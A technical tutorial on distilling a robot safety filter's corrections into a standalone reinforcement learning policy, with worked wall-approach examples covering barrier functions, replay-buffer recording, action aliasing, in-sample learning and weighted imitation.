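# Distilling safety-filter corrections into a standalone reinforcement learning policy

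## What a safety filter does, and why a policy trained behind one can fail alone

Safety-filter distillation trains a robot's control policy to avoid accidents on its own by learning from a safety filter's corrections. The filter sits between the policy and the machine. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe action. Engineers often add a filter before training starts because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some errors break hardware. They use distillation when they want to keep the safe behaviour but remove the filter. The result is called a distilled policy, and running it without the filter is called filter-free deployment. This is difficult because a policy that never caused a collision during months of filtered training may cause one within a fraction of a second once the filter is removed.

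### Policies, rewards and critics

A policy maps the state of a system (for a robot, its position and perhaps its velocity) to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the controller draws an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future.

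For continuous actions such as speeds and torques, most algorithms are actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The critic, q(x, u), estimates the return from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. Its training target for a recorded step is the reward at that step plus γ times the critic's estimate at the next state. The actor is the policy itself. If it outputs a single action for each state, its update multiplies the derivative of the action with respect to the network's parameters by the derivative of q with respect to the action. Wherever q is flat in the action, the second derivative is zero, and so is the actor's update.

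Neither network represents any action as forbidden. A designer can penalize each collision in the reward, but the penalty has no effect until the robot collides.

### The nearest safe action

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a filter as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies the intended action when leaving it unchanged would risk a catastrophic failure. The paper distinguishes states that have already failed from states that are unsafe. For example, a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away is unsafe before it hits anything, because no action can prevent the crash. A useful filter therefore has to intervene before the system reaches an unsafe state, and the safe action set at each state must contain only actions that leave some way to stay safe.

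Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) write the correction as an optimisation problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The filter takes the proposed action u and finds the action v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² subject to s(x, v) ≤ 0, where s defines the set of safe actions at state x. If u is already safe, v equals u; otherwise, v lies on the boundary of the set. They assume that the set is convex, which guarantees a single nearest point. The gap is the difference between u and v.

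A control barrier function (CBF) is one way to obtain such a constraint. It is a function h of the state, non-negative on the safe set, and the filter accepts an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. (The general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Deep inside the safe set h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all, so a system that starts inside and always obeys the condition stays inside. For h to qualify as a CBF, at least one action has to satisfy the condition at every state. Otherwise the filter would have nothing to return.

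When the robot sets its velocity directly, the condition is linear in the action: a·v ≥ b, with a the gradient of h and b = −αh. For a single constraint of this kind the nearest safe action has a closed form, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use in place of a numerical solver:

v = u, if a·u ≥ b

v = u + ((b − a·u)/‖a‖²) a, otherwise

The second line shifts the proposal along a just far enough to turn the inequality into an equality, without changing the components perpendicular to a. With several constraints, such as two obstacles and another robot, the filter generally has to solve a quadratic programme (an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) at each step.

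### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall, and its only action is its speed u towards the wall, up to 2 m/s. Let h be the distance left before a safety margin of 0.075 m begins, so h is 0 at the edge of the margin and −0.075 m at the wall. Let α be 3 per second and the time step 0.05 s. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses these values for simulated disc-shaped robots that steer around obstacles and one another.

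Since h shrinks at speed u, the barrier condition reduces to u ≤ 3h. At h = 0.2 m, the filter allows at most 0.6 m/s. If the policy proposes 2 m/s, the filter returns 0.6 m/s and the gap is 1.4 m/s. The closed form gives the same answer. With a = −1, b = −0.6 and a·u = −2, the correction is (−0.6 + 2) × (−1) = −1.4. If the robot were also moving sideways along the wall, the filter would leave that part of its velocity unchanged.

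Here is what happens if the policy goes on proposing 2 m/s.

| | Speed with the filter | h with the filter | h without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.200 m | 0.200 m |
| After step 1 | 0.60 m/s | 0.170 m | 0.100 m |
| After step 2 | 0.51 m/s | 0.145 m | 0.000 m |
| After step 3 | 0.43 m/s | 0.123 m | the robot hits the wall |

With the filter, h shrinks by a factor of 0.85 at each step. After one second the robot is about 8 mm from the edge of the margin, and it never crosses. Without the filter, the robot moves 0.1 m per step, and after two steps only 0.075 m remains, which is too little for a third.

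The factor 0.85 is 1 − αΔt, where Δt is the time step. It is exact here because h is a linear function of position. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that h also falls no faster than this for round obstacles and pairs of robots, as long as αΔt is at most 1. Every filtered run (one in which the system executes only corrected actions) that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. For barriers of other shapes, Yang and colleagues derive a similar bound with an extra error term that shrinks faster than the time step. They regard steps of about 0.01 s or less as small enough in practice.

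The robot in this example can stop instantly, so it could have driven two more steps at full speed without entering the margin. The 1.4 m/s gap therefore does not mean that a crash was imminent. How early a filter intervenes is a design choice. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) expresses it as the fraction of the remaining h that the system may use up in one step. At a fraction of 1, the filter only prevents the system from leaving the safe set, while a fraction near 0 makes it intervene early and more gradually. The wall filter uses 0.15. At a setting of 1, it would allow 4 m/s at h = 0.2 m and would not change the 2 m/s proposal until the third step. Distilling a filter copies its caution along with its safety, so designers should decide beforehand how much caution they want.

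The robot's ability to stop instantly is also the example's main simplification. A robot that commands acceleration needs distance to brake, and it can coast into states where no available acceleration satisfies the barrier condition. Gadipudi and colleagues let the filter violate the constraint in those states, at a steep penalty, so that it always returns an action. They don't claim to guarantee collision-free training for such robots, although they recorded no collisions in their training runs.

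### Predictive and learned filters

A predictive filter simulates ahead instead of using a hand-written barrier function. In the simplest version that Hsu and colleagues describe, the filter checks whether a fallback controller, such as one that brakes to a halt, could still reach a known safe state after the proposed action. If not, the fallback takes over. More elaborate versions compute a short plan that stays safe throughout and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies a predictive filter to autonomous and assisted racing, where cars run at their physical limits.

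A learned filter uses a neural network to estimate which states are still recoverable. It can scale to larger systems than exact methods can. According to Hsu and colleagues, exact numerical computation of the largest safe set is limited to about six continuous state variables, and a legged robot has many more. However, the network provides no safety guarantee on its own.

These differences affect distillation. A filter that switches to a fallback can return an action far from a proposal that was only slightly unsafe, so the distance between the two actions is a poor measure of danger. A learned filter makes mistakes, and a policy trained to copy it cannot distinguish the wrong corrections from the right ones.

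### Why the policy can fail alone

A safety guarantee for corrected actions does not extend to the actions the policy proposes. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a policy trained with a safety mechanism in the loop therefore does not inherit the guarantee when it runs unfiltered. The wall example shows two separate reasons why.

Unsafe proposals have no consequences in the training data. Whether the policy proposes 0.6, 1 or 2 m/s at h = 0.2 m, the robot drives at 0.6 m/s, arrives at h = 0.17 m and collects the same reward. The true value of a proposal is therefore flat from 0.6 m/s upwards, so nothing in the actor's update would lower a proposal from 2 m/s to 0.6 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A learned critic will not be perfectly flat, but its errors need not favour safer proposals. The filter allows 2 m/s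 more than about 0.67 m from the margin, and driving fast is better there, so a network that generalises from those states could easily assign high values to fast proposals near the wall as well. Gadipudi and colleagues warn that actor-critic methods can overvalue unsafe proposals whose effects the filter has corrected.

In the filtered environment, proposing 2 m/s at the wall is exactly as good as proposing 0.6 m/s. A policy that proposes 2 m/s can therefore be optimal, so the proposal is not a sign that training went badly.

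The training data also lack the states that unsafe proposals lead to. Filtered runs approach h = 0 but never reach it, whereas the unfiltered robot reaches it after two steps. This gap in the data is small in one dimension but much larger for a robot with momentum, because being 10 cm from a wall at full speed is a different state from being 10 cm away and moving slowly. A working filter will almost never let the robot get that close at full speed, so the policy has to extrapolate if it reaches such a state.

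Because the policy faced no consequences for unsafe proposals during training, it can reach states missing from its training when it runs without the filter. For robots that set their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that the filtered and unfiltered runs are identical as long as every proposal satisfies the filter's constraints. After the first unsafe proposal, the runs diverge, and the unfiltered policy may have to recover from a situation it was never trained on. In a navigation task of Yang and colleagues, a policy trained with only the filter succeeded in 98.8% of test environments with the filter on and in 38.7% with it off.

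### Removing the filter or keeping it

The simplest remedy is to keep the filter running after training, and the clearest drawback is computing time, especially for teams of robots. Each pair of robots adds a constraint, and the number of pairs grows from three in a team of three to 190 in a team of twenty. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 0.3 ms per solve for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty, which is about a third of their 50 ms control period. Their distilled policy took 0.6 ms per robot at every team size.

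The 16.9 ms do not include the time to gather every robot's state and proposed action in one place, which must happen before the solver can start on the joint problem. A distilled policy can run on each robot from that robot's own sensor readings.

Yang and colleagues, who work with humanoid robots, give noisy sensing as another reason to remove the filter. A filter computes its correction from an estimate of the state, so if the estimate is wrong, the correction is too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a filter needs beyond correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Noisy sensing seems a weaker reason for removal than computing time, since a distilled policy reads the same noisy sensors. Yang and colleagues argue that a policy can learn during training to map noisy observations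 to safe actions, but this is an empirical claim and has to be tested.

Another complaint about safety filters is frequent intervention, but this is not necessarily a reason to remove them. A filter prioritizes its constraints over the task, so constant correction can push a robot far from what it was meant to do. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. It keeps the filter and trains the model on more diverse demonstrations, so that a correction is less likely to push the robot into a situation its training did not cover.

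Others hold that the filter should stay in place after training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider a perfect filter, which always returns a safe action and overrides only proposals that would take the system outside the largest possible safe set. They prove that a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety. They advise training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. In their experiments with a simulated car, a filter that checked proposals by simulating a fallback recorded no violations during training on two tasks with five random seeds each, and final performance matched or beat that of the unfiltered baselines. A learned filter without the simulation step allowed some violations, though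 fewer than the baselines had.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to contests between two robots, again provided the same filter is present in training and deployment. Its method beat eight other safe-learning methods in a simulated touchdown game played by four-legged robots. *FAITH* (2026) also deploys the policy and its filter together, and leaves safety out of the task reward.

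These results are good evidence against the worry that filters reduce performance, but they don't address the computing time and communication a filter needs. Oh and colleagues' theorem also doesn't show that the policy is safe by itself, since a policy that proposes 2 m/s at the wall satisfies it just as well as one that proposes 0.6 m/s. An engineer with a single robot, a reliable state estimate and time to spare in each control step has a strong case for keeping the filter, but may still want to distil its corrections into the policy so that the filter rarely has to act.

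### Three routes to a distilled policy

Imitation trains the policy to reproduce the filter's output, so at h = 0.2 m it pulls the policy's output towards 0.6 m/s. Another method adds a penalty to the reward for the gap between the proposed and corrected speeds. If the penalty is squared, it is 1.96 for a proposal of 2 m/s and 0.01 for one of 0.7 m/s, so the critic's value differs between them even though both lead to the same next state. The remaining method makes the correction a differentiable final layer of the policy, such as a projection or barrier layer, and passes the critic's gradient back through it. In the wall example, that gradient vanishes whenever the proposal exceeds 0.6 m/s, because a small change in the proposal then leaves the corrected speed unchanged. The layer is also itself a filter, so if it must be removed at deployment, the network underneath has to be safe without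 it, and training through the layer does not ensure that. Researchers also combine these methods. Gadipudi and colleagues imitate the filter and penalise constraint violations in the policy's loss, while Yang and colleagues train with the filter active and put a penalty in the reward.

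## Recording the data: which action the learner is told it took

Each step of a filtered run produces a state x, a proposed action u, a corrected action v, a reward r and a next state x′. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm accepts only one action per step, so the designer has to choose whether to record u or v.

Take the robot at h = 0.2 m, and let the reward be the distance it covers in the step.

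| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Reward | Next h | Next h without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.5 cm | 0.175 m | 0.175 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 3 cm | 0.170 m | 0.170 m |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 3 cm | 0.170 m | 0.165 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 3 cm | 0.170 m | 0.150 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 3 cm | 0.170 m | 0.100 m |

A record that pairs 2 m/s with a next h of 0.170 m is correct for the filtered robot but wrong for the unfiltered one. A record that pairs 0.6 m/s with the same next h is correct for both, because the filter passes 0.6 m/s unchanged. This is a good reason to store the corrected action if the filter will eventually be removed, but some algorithms don't allow storing it.

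### On-policy algorithms need the proposal

On-policy algorithms, such as PPO and A2C, update the policy from steps that the current policy has just taken and then discard them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, who trained drone controllers behind a predictive filter, write that these algorithms must store the proposed action. The reason is in the update, which averages

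A · ∇ log π(u | x)

over the recorded steps. Here π(u | x) is the probability density with which the policy proposes u, the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the step turned out than the policy's average from x. The formula assumes that u came from π. Corrected actions follow a different distribution, because the filter moves all the unsafe proposals onto the boundary of the safe action set. A lump of probability builds up there that the smooth density π does not contain.

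The error can reverse the update. Suppose the policy at h = 0.2 m draws its speed from a normal distribution with mean 1 m/s and standard deviation 0.5 m/s. About 79% of the draws exceed 0.6 m/s, and the robot drives at 0.6 m/s each time. A higher mean would make it do so more often, because more draws would exceed the limit, so the derivative for that speed should be positive. The derivative of the log-density with respect to the mean is (u − mean)/variance. At the corrected speed, it is (0.6 − 1)/0.25 = −1.6, which has the wrong sign. Averaged over the proposals that led to 0.6 m/s, it is about +0.74, which is correct.

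The correct update can make the policy less safe without the filter, which works against distillation. If faster is better, the steps at 0.6 m/s have a positive advantage, and the update raises the mean further above the limit. This is sensible while the filter is in place, because with a mean of 2 m/s, a random draw will hardly ever slow the robot down. The mistaken update doesn't reliably make the policy safer either. It pulls the mean towards 0.6 m/s after steps with a positive advantage but pushes it up, away from 0.6 m/s, after steps with a negative one. Training the policy to imitate corrected actions avoids this upward push by giving every action a positive weight.

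Programmers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last stage of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this choice makes no difference for on-policy algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only V(x), the expected return from state x. A2C, for example, computes its advantage from a weighted sum of r + γV(x′) − V(x) terms, which don't contain an action. In both arrangements, the policy's proposed action u enters the update only through log π(u | x), so two runs that start from the same parameters and use the same data make identical updates.

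If the actions form a finite list, the algorithm can avoid having to choose which action to record. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contrasts a post-shield, which overwrites unsafe actions, with a pre-shield, which removes them from the list before the algorithm chooses. Post-shields are easier to add to existing code, though naive integration can harm learning. With a pre-shield, the chosen action is always the executed one, and some versions of PPO and deep Q-learning already accept a list of forbidden actions. But a network that can never select a forbidden action gets no training signal against it, so removing the pre-shield at deployment causes much the same problem as removing a filter.

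### Off-policy algorithms can use either action

Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC and TD3, keep old steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, whichever controller produced them. They fit q(x, u) to the recorded outcomes of whatever actions are in the buffer. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore allow either storing the proposed action or treating the filter as an expert and storing its correction.

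If the buffer holds proposals, q estimates the return from proposing an action in the filtered environment. The rest of the algorithm can stay as it is. The training target for q can use the policy's raw proposal as the action at the next state, since q takes proposals as input.

If the buffer holds corrected actions, q estimates the return from executing an action. Because the buffer contains no unsafe actions, q has no data outside the safe action set, so two parts of the algorithm have to change. First, the policy's next proposal must pass through the filter before it enters the training target. Second, the actor's update must change because it follows the slope of q at the policy's output, and if that output is an unsafe 2 m/s, no recorded step supports the slope there. The actor can send its output through a projection layer before q evaluates it, although the layer's gradient vanishes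 in the direction of the correction. Alternatively, the actor can learn without using the slope of q.

An easy mistake is to store the corrected actions in the buffer and change nothing else. The code will still run, but the critic's values will be arbitrary for the actions the filter rejected, which are the ones that matter most.

Some designs store both actions as two transitions with the same outcome. This fills the gap in the critic's data, but it also explicitly trains the critic to give 2 m/s and 0.6 m/s the same value.

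A penalty on the gap between the proposed and corrected actions distinguishes proposals that result in the same action, but the penalised reward must be recorded with the proposal. If it were recorded with the corrected action, the squared penalty for an action of 0.6 m/s could be anything from 0 to 1.96, depending on the proposal, which is not an input to the critic. The critic would average these penalties and undervalue a safe action.

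| What the buffer holds | On-policy | Off-policy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and task reward | Valid | Valid | The critic is flat across unsafe proposals |
| Corrected action and task reward | Biased | Valid if next actions are filtered | The critic has no data on unsafe actions |
| Both, as separate transitions | Biased | Valid | The critic is flat across unsafe proposals |
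| Proposal and penalised reward | Valid | Valid | The penalty changes the objective |

### Action aliasing and the flat critic

Markgraf and colleagues give action aliasing an exact form. Let b be a point on the boundary of a convex safe action set. The normal cone at b contains every direction n with n·(s − b) ≤ 0 for all safe actions s; these are the directions that lead straight out of the set. The filter maps every unsafe action of the form b + ζn, with ζ > 0, back to b. All of these proposals therefore lead to the same distribution of rewards and next states as b itself, and it follows that

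q(x, b + ζn) = q(x, b).

The paper calls this a flat-lining critic. The same equality holds for the advantage. In the wall example, b is 0.6 m/s, n points towards the wall, and b + ζn covers every faster proposal.

Only the slope along n disappears. If the robot also moves along the wall, its speed in that direction still changes the outcome, and the critic can still improve it. In the corner of a room, 0.2 m from both safety margins, the filter turns every proposal with more than 0.6 m/s towards each wall into the same pair of speeds, so the critic is flat in both directions.

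A flat critic can also reduce performance while the filter is still on. Suppose the robot's target is 1.5 cm ahead, so the best speed for this step is 0.3 m/s. A policy that proposes 2 m/s executes 0.6 m/s and overshoots, but even a perfect critic can't teach it to propose a lower speed, because the critic's gradient is zero at 2 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues show this effect for a simulated quadrotor held at a single state. They trained a critic on random actions and then used it to update a policy for 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the policy found the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy never entered the safe action set, and projecting its final action would not have given the best one either. Oh and colleagues' theorem that filtering does not reduce reward applies to policies that are already optimal, so it doesn't rule this out.

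Markgraf and colleagues point out that a learned critic's errors may lessen the problem. The true value has a kink at 0.6 m/s, where it turns from sloped to flat. A neural network tends to smooth this kink, so some of the safe side's slope probably carries over to the unsafe side. Whether that helps a distilled policy depends on the direction of the slope. When the target is 1.5 cm ahead, the value decreases as speed increases from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s, and a smoothed critic would push a proposal of 0.7 m/s back down. When the target is far beyond the safety margin's edge, the value increases with speed up to 0.6 m/s, and the same smoothing would push the proposal up.

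Their experiments support the milder claim that the flat critic does not necessarily prevent the policy from learning. They compared two arrangements of TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs a single action per state. In the first, the filter was part of the environment and the critic evaluated proposed actions. In the second, the filter was part of the policy and the critic evaluated corrected actions. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles and managing a building's energy use, with seven training runs for each. The first arrangement was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the second was slightly better. Several runs of the second arrangement failed to converge.

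This isn't a clean test of what to store, because the second arrangement also had to pass gradients through a projection. The scores are also returns, which don't measure whether the proposals became safe. Ablations by Gadipudi and colleagues are more informative about safety. They trained a SAC policy behind the filter on a crossing task with three robots and four obstacles. When they removed the filter, every robot reached its goal, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision, so any errors in the critic had not made the policy safe.

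### Learning only from executed actions

A critic can avoid aliasing if training evaluates it only on actions that a robot executed. This approach, called in-sample learning, comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm has to learn from a fixed dataset. Gadipudi and colleagues use one such method, implicit Q-learning (IQL). Their buffer stores both the original and the corrected action, but the critic uses only the corrected one.

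IQL trains q together with the state value V. Leaving aside the details for several robots, it minimises the averages of two losses over the buffer:

loss for q: (q(x, v) − r − γV(x′))²

loss for V: |τ − 1[z < 0]| · z², with z = q(x, v) − V(x)

The term 1[z < 0] equals 1 when z is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ is a number between 0.5 and 1. The loss for q looks like an ordinary critic's, except that its target uses V(x′) and so needs no action at the next state. The loss for V uses the lower estimate from slowly updated copies of two critics, a common precaution against overestimation.

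The loss for V is called an expectile loss, and it replaces the search for the best action. With τ = 0.5 it is an ordinary squared error, and V becomes the average value of the executed actions, including poor ones from early exploration. A larger τ makes it costlier for V to be too low than too high, which moves V towards the best of them. Suppose the buffer contains three equally common speeds at some state, with values 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2. With τ = 0.7, the setting Gadipudi and colleagues use, the minimum is where

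0.7 × (3 − V) = 0.3 × ((V − 1) + (V − 2)),

which gives V ≈ 2.31. With τ = 0.9 it is about 2.73, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches 3. At no setting does V exceed the best value in the data, so an imagined reward for driving at 2 m/s near the wall cannot enter it. Raising τ has a cost, though. V then depends on the few highest estimates, and some of those are high by mistake or because of a lucky outcome.

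The policy then learns by regression onto the executed actions, with more weight on those with higher advantage. At h = 0.2 m it learns from speeds of at most 0.6 m/s, whatever speeds earlier policies proposed. On the crossing task where SAC collided in 98.3% of unfiltered episodes, IQL collided in 8.0%. An 8% collision rate is still far from safe, partly because the buffer lacks the near-collision states that filtered runs never reach.

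IQL also saves computing time, because its value learning draws no new actions and so never calls the filter. A critic of corrected actions that uses next actions drawn from the policy has to filter them first. Gadipudi and colleagues make two updates per environment step, each on 4,096 transitions, so with such a critic they would need 8,192 filter calls per step. At 0.4 ms per call, this takes about 3 seconds, roughly 65 times their 50 ms control period. Storing filter outputs from earlier updates would not help, because the policy's proposed next actions change whenever the policy does.

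They raise the same objection to conservative Q-learning, another offline method, which lowers the critic's estimates at actions drawn from the policy. They add that it evaluates the critic at exactly the raw actions whose values aliasing leaves undetermined. The objection about computation time seems stronger, since a designer roughly wants to lower the value of unsafe proposals here, but it applies only to filters that are slow to solve. For the robot and the wall, the filter returns the smaller of u and 3h, and 8,192 calls take almost no time.

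The main limitation of in-sample learning is that it can only choose among actions that some controller has tried, so the buffer has to contain good ones. Gadipudi and colleagues begin training with 5,000 steps from a simple controller that drives towards the goal, with added noise. After that, the controller's proposals replace the policy's with probability 0.3 in each of 16 parallel simulations, which keeps successful trips in the buffer. An on-policy algorithm could not learn from the controller's steps as if they were its own.

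### What to log

Storage is cheap compared with repeating a filtered training run, especially on hardware. A log with the following entries keeps every method in the later sections available:

- The full state and each robot's own observation. The filter needs the full state to answer new queries, while a policy that runs on each robot reads only the observation.
- The proposed action as the policy drew it, before any clipping to actuator limits, with its log-probability at that time. On-policy updates need both, and the reward penalty needs the proposal.
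- The corrected action, which serves as the target for imitation and the input to an in-sample critic.
- The task reward without any penalty. The gap follows from the two actions, so a designer can change the penalty's weight later without collecting new data.
- The next state, and whether the episode ended there or only ran out of time. An algorithm that confuses the two will give the wrong value to the last state.
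- The filter's settings and constraint values, and whether its optimisation had a solution. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues redraw any starting state from which the filter finds no safe plan. The rejected states are worth keeping too, since they show where the filter cannot supply a label.
- The controller that made the proposal, so that on-policy updates can leave out steps from a warm-up controller.

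## Training the policy to imitate the corrected actions

Behind a filter, even a perfect critic gives the policy no reason to lower an unsafe proposal, but the corrected action is a direct target for it. The basic imitation loss is the average over recorded steps of

‖π(x) − v‖²

where π(x) is the policy's action at state x and v is the corrected action. If the policy outputs 2 m/s at h = 0.2 m, the loss is 1.4² = 1.96 and its derivative with respect to the speed is 2.8, so gradient descent lowers the speed. The derivative falls to 0.8 at 1 m/s and to zero at 0.6 m/s. The log already contains v, so training needs no new filter calls and no gradient through the filter. For a policy that draws random actions, Gadipudi and colleagues apply the loss to the mean, which is the action their robots execute at deployment.

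Storing corrected actions for an off-policy critic is not enough to ensure that the policy imitates them. The critic learns their values, but the policy may still output actions far from them.

### Weighting the steps

The log also contains safe but useless actions. If an early policy crept towards a distant wall at 0.1 m/s, the filter passed that speed unchanged, and the basic loss copies it like any other. This is why Gadipudi and colleagues weight each step by its advantage, a method known as advantage-weighted regression. Their loss is the average of

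W · ‖π(x) − v‖² / u_max²

with

W ∝ (1 + 5c) · min(exp(3A), 100)

c = min(‖v − u‖ / u_max, 1)

Here A = q(x, v) − V(x) is the advantage of the corrected action, from the IQL critic, and c is the size of the gap as a fraction of u_max, the largest allowed action (2 m/s for the robot at the wall). A is clipped to a fixed range, and the weights are scaled to average 1. A step whose advantage is 0.5 higher than another's counts e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as much.

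The factor 1 + 5c gives more weight to steps the filter corrected. It is 1 for an uncorrected step and at most 6. A correction from 2 to 0.6 m/s has c = 0.7 and a factor of 4.5, while one from 0.7 to 0.6 m/s has a factor of 1.25.

Corrections need the extra weight because they become rare as training goes on, and the other steps then dominate the loss. For example, 1,000 steps might include ten corrections from 2 to 0.6 m/s near the wall and 990 uncorrected steps at 2 m/s in the open. A policy that always outputs 2 m/s has an average squared error of 10 × 1.96 / 1,000 ≈ 0.02. A policy that copies every correction exactly but is off by 0.14 m/s in the open has about the same error. So the basic loss can look nearly converged while the policy still drives into the wall every time. Weighting the corrections by 4.5 raises their share of the total weight from 1% to 4.3%, and ignoring them then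 adds as much loss as an error of 0.30 m/s in the open.

A network with unlimited capacity and training time would fit both the numerous steps in the open and the steps near the wall. Real networks use the same parameters at every state, and *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* shows that a gradient update on the correction at one state also changes the actions at others. Training on the many steps in the open can therefore pull the policy's actions near the wall back up.

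The factor is a fairly weak remedy. In this example, the corrections would need a factor of 99 to carry half the weight. An advantage 0.6 lower is also enough to cancel the largest factor, which is 6. Gadipudi and colleagues report no run with a different factor, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

Extra weight on corrected actions also moves the policy towards the boundary of the safe action set, because corrected actions lie on that boundary. If half the steps at h = 0.2 m are uncorrected at 0.3 m/s and the other half are corrected from 2 m/s to 0.6 m/s, the average target is 0.45 m/s without the extra weight and 0.55 m/s with it. Both targets are safe, but the weighted one leaves less room for error.

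Squared error penalizes safe and unsafe mistakes of the same size equally. With a target of 0.6 m/s, outputs of 0.5 and 0.7 m/s have the same loss, although only 0.7 m/s breaks the constraint. Gadipudi and colleagues add a squared penalty on the part of the policy's action that violates the constraint, with ten times the weight of the imitation loss on the same states. With both terms, the loss at 0.7 m/s is eleven times the loss at 0.5 m/s.

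Giving corrections their own gradient steps is another way to keep them from being swamped. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* starts from demonstrations that may be unsafe. It alternates one step towards the demonstrated actions with a block of steps that move the policy's actions towards the filter's output, and the blocks grow longer as training proceeds. On a simulated racing task with no filter at deployment, this cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% at the same lap time. Adding a weighted violation penalty to the imitation loss left about six times as many violations, even at its best weight. It's not clear that the separate steps caused the improvement, though. The paper attributes the gain in racing to the data that the improved policies collected during training, because corrections are sparse in that task and the conditions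 of the convergence proof don't hold there.

### How earlier systems used the corrections

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) wanted each policy update to start from the actions the system executed, rather than from raw proposals that might be far from safe. Their controller adds the corrections from all earlier training iterations to the policy's output, then filters the sum. Computing the old corrections exactly would mean storing every earlier policy and solving an optimisation problem for each, so they train a second network to approximate the total of these corrections.

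Suppose the policy proposes 1.5 m/s at h = 0.2 m. The filter's correction is −0.9 m/s, which the second network learns to output there. If the next update raises the policy's own output to 1.7 m/s, the two networks' outputs sum to 0.8 m/s. The filter then subtracts another 0.2 m/s, and the second network's target becomes −1.1 m/s.

The second network receives only the state, so with a stochastic policy it learns an average correction. If the policy draws 0.4 and 2 m/s equally often, the corrections are 0 and −1.4 m/s, which average −0.7 m/s. Adding this average to the draws gives −0.3 and 1.3 m/s, so the robot backs away from the wall half the time and the proposed speed is still unsafe the other half. Imitating the corrected actions would give a single target of 0.5 m/s, the average of the corrected speeds of 0.4 and 0.6 m/s.

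Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a line of five and on a pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, using a pendulum model whose mass and length were 40% off. The filtered controllers had no violations on either task. In the car task, almost every trial of the same algorithms without a filter had a collision. In the pendulum runs they plot, the filter was active under the first policy and inactive under the last. However, they did not remove the filter, and their algorithm returns it and both networks as one controller. The filter's inactivity suggests that the networks act safely in the states those runs visited, but it doesn't show what they would do elsewhere.

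Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, let imitation run in both directions. Their system, REVEL, pairs a neural policy with a shield, here a simple piecewise linear controller that a computer has proved safe. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the neural action could take the system out of a set of states where the shield is known to be safe. If so, the shield acts instead. Each training round has three steps:

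- Lift: the neural policy starts as a copy of the shield. Training a network to imitate the shield is one way to make the copy.
- Update: reinforcement learning improves the neural policy, while the shield and the monitor stay the same.
- Project: a new shield imitates the improved policy. After every gradient step, the algorithm moves the shield's parameters back into a range that a verifier has proved safe.

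The new shield allows more actions than the old one, so the policy isn't limited to the cautious behavior of the first hand-written controller. REVEL did better than a version with a fixed shield on four of ten benchmarks, and by a wide margin on two of them. Two standard algorithms without a shield each violated safety during training on eight of the ten. Updating the shield is slow, and took an average of 87% of training time on the eight benchmarks with harder safety properties. Verifying the neural policy directly would have been even slower, since the best tools of the time failed to verify any of these networks within half an hour.

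Anderson and colleagues keep the monitor and the shield in the final controller. But the last shield is itself a policy, distilled from the neural one, and its safety proof does not depend on the monitor. An engineer who needed to drop the monitor could deploy that shield alone if it performed well enough. The proof assumes a hand-built model that bounds the system's worst-case behavior, and each benchmark's safety property covers only a limited time.

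*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) removes the filter. It trains a network for teams of robots to copy the solution of the quadratic programme that a barrier filter solves. Solving the programme requires data from every robot, while the network uses only what one robot senses. The barrier function is itself a neural network that improves during training, so errors in the target actions change along with the errors in the network's imitation. Collisions can occur during training because the system periodically runs the learned controller in simulation without a filter, and it uses any collisions as examples of unsafe states.

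A policy trained with eight robots and eight obstacles guided more than 98% of robots with linear dynamics to their goals without a collision, in tests with up to 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles. For robots with nonlinear dynamics, such as a realistic small drone, the success rate was lower but above 55%, compared with less than 10% for an earlier version of the method. So copying a barrier programme can produce a policy that works without one, but good results on simple robots are weak evidence that the method will work as well on robots that are harder to control.

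### Choosing the action to filter

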